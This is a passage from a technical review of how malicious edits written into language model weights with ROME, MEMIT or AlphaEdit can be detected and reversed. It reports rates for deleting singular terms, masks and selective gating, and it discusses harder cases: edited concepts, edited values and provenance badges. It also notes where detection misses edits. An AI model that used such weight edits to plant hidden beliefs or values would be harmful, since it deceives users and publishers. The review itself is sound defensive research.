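| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 0.3% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 0.1% | 64% | 2,162 |

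Tracing fails almost completely on AlphaEdit, probably because AlphaEdit doesn't make the new answer as dominant. Reversal still works to some extent, but on Llama-3-8B it deletes more than half of the 4,096 terms in each edited matrix. The team tested general ability only on Llama models edited with ROME, with 15 terms deleted, and found no loss compared with the edited models before deletion. This doesn't show that a model would keep its general ability after losing thousands of terms.

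The table also uses the number of deleted terms that worked best in the test, which a real defender wouldn't know in advance. This hardly matters for ROME, because deleting 15 terms worked almost as well on every model. When 1,000 MEMIT edits were made together, the best reversal rates fell to between 47% and 67%.

Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask, a list of individual weights to set to zero, on 3,000 edits, then tested it on other edits. The mask set 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer to zero. For 68% to 82% of the test edits, the model then no longer gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Both sets of edits involved the same ten relations, so it isn't clear how far the mask generalizes.

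Their explanation is that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place but make the edited layer's signal so strong that attention in later layers concentrates on it, which keeps the model from retrieving the old fact by other routes. Applying the mask before an edit cut edit success from 98% to 38%, which supports the idea that different edits depend on some of the same weights. The mask might also be used to make a model harder to edit, although anyone with the weights could try a method that it doesn't cover.

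### Undoing only the harmful edits

Deleting the strongest terms removes useful corrections along with harmful edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to separate them. They suspect that each edit occupies only a few entries of the strong terms, so they shrink individual entries and leave the others alone. Each direction gets a list of gates $g$ between 0 and 1:

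$$\tilde{u}_i = g_i^{u} \odot u_i, \qquad \tilde{v}_i = g_i^{v} \odot v_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The method then restores each direction to its original length and rebuilds the matrix. Training sets the gates so that the model's answers about the harmful edits match those of a reference model with all the strong terms deleted. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the last token of the subject's name, where these editing methods store a fact.

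The team made 100 edits to each model and undid 50 of them. For comparison, they used AlphaEdit to edit the same 50 facts back towards the reference model's answers. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B's next token matched the original model's for the 50 undone edits, and the edited model's for the 50 that should stay.

| Edits and dataset | Undone edits, before reversal | Undone edits, gates | Undone edits, editing back | Other edits kept, gates | Other edits kept, editing back |
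|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 28% | 76% | 76% | 84% | 91% |
| ROME, ZsRE | 3% | 73% | 61% | 87% | 86% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 21% | 59% | 59% | 55% | 77% |
| MEMIT, ZsRE | 3% | 47% | 38% | 49% | 47% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 26% | 50% | 51% | 57% | 79% |
| AlphaEdit, ZsRE | 5% | 41% | 40% | 49% | 46% |

The method separates ROME edits fairly well, but with MEMIT and AlphaEdit it lost about half of the edits it was supposed to keep. Jiang and colleagues emphasize that it preserves the other edits better than editing back does. That is true on ZsRE, especially for GPT-2 XL and Mistral-7B, but editing back kept more of them on CounterFact. The method keeps more of the other edits when it undoes only one. For AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL with ZsRE, it kept 95% of them when it undid one edit and 77% when it undid 50.

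It also assumes that somebody has already identified the harmful edits. In practice, a detector would identify them, and any it missed would stay in the model.

### Edits to concepts and values

These defences were built for facts, and the only broader edits they have been tested on are the biased and offensive statements that Li and colleagues used. Some of the methods should still work on other broader edits. A new definition written with ROME has the same mathematical form as a new fact, so deleting the strongest terms might remove it. Tracing an edited definition could be harder, because definitions are long and EditScope did slightly worse on a dataset with longer answers.

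If someone redefined "publisher" in a model, a tester would have to ask for the definition to detect the edit, because the model would still categorize most instances as before. Its answer to a question about Victoria University Press, for example, might look entirely normal. Testers could use a classifier to check the definitions of a few hundred important concepts, but it would first have to learn to recognize edited definitions.

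Value edits are the hardest to detect and undo, because there is no inserted answer to trace and a confident answer to a dilemma may be part of the model's ordinary character. The change may also not be low-rank. An edit like NeVA's, if written into the weights, would alter about 430 neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama-3-8B, so deleting a few strong terms would probably miss most of it. Comparing the model's choices with those of a trusted version over many situations seems more promising. This could also reveal Behavior Editing towards bad conduct if it changes answers as widely as Huang and colleagues report, but it would miss a change confined to one situation.

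An edit made through the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so inspecting them can't reveal it. According to Youssef and colleagues' position paper, earlier work reversed such edits with specially trained tokens. This method requires access to the model, so users of a remote service can't apply it themselves.

### What provenance checks would add

A record of where a model came from and how its publisher changed it would help with every kind of edit, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the edit's effects. The simplest check, a digital signature on the weights, would expose a copy altered after the publisher signed it, but it wouldn't help if the publisher made the harmful edit.

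Youssef and colleagues want sites to verify that a shared model results only from the training its publisher claims. A site could repeat the training and compare the weights, but this would be expensive for large models and would require the publisher to share the data. Training on different hardware may also produce different weights, so the site would have to decide how much difference to allow, and a small edit might fall within that margin.

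They also propose a voluntary badge for publishers who declare their edits. A dishonest publisher could leave an edit out, so unless somebody checked the declarations, the badge would mostly help users understand honest changes. Their most ambitious idea is a model that loses its general abilities when anyone edits it without a private key. They offer no method for building one and acknowledge that it may be difficult.
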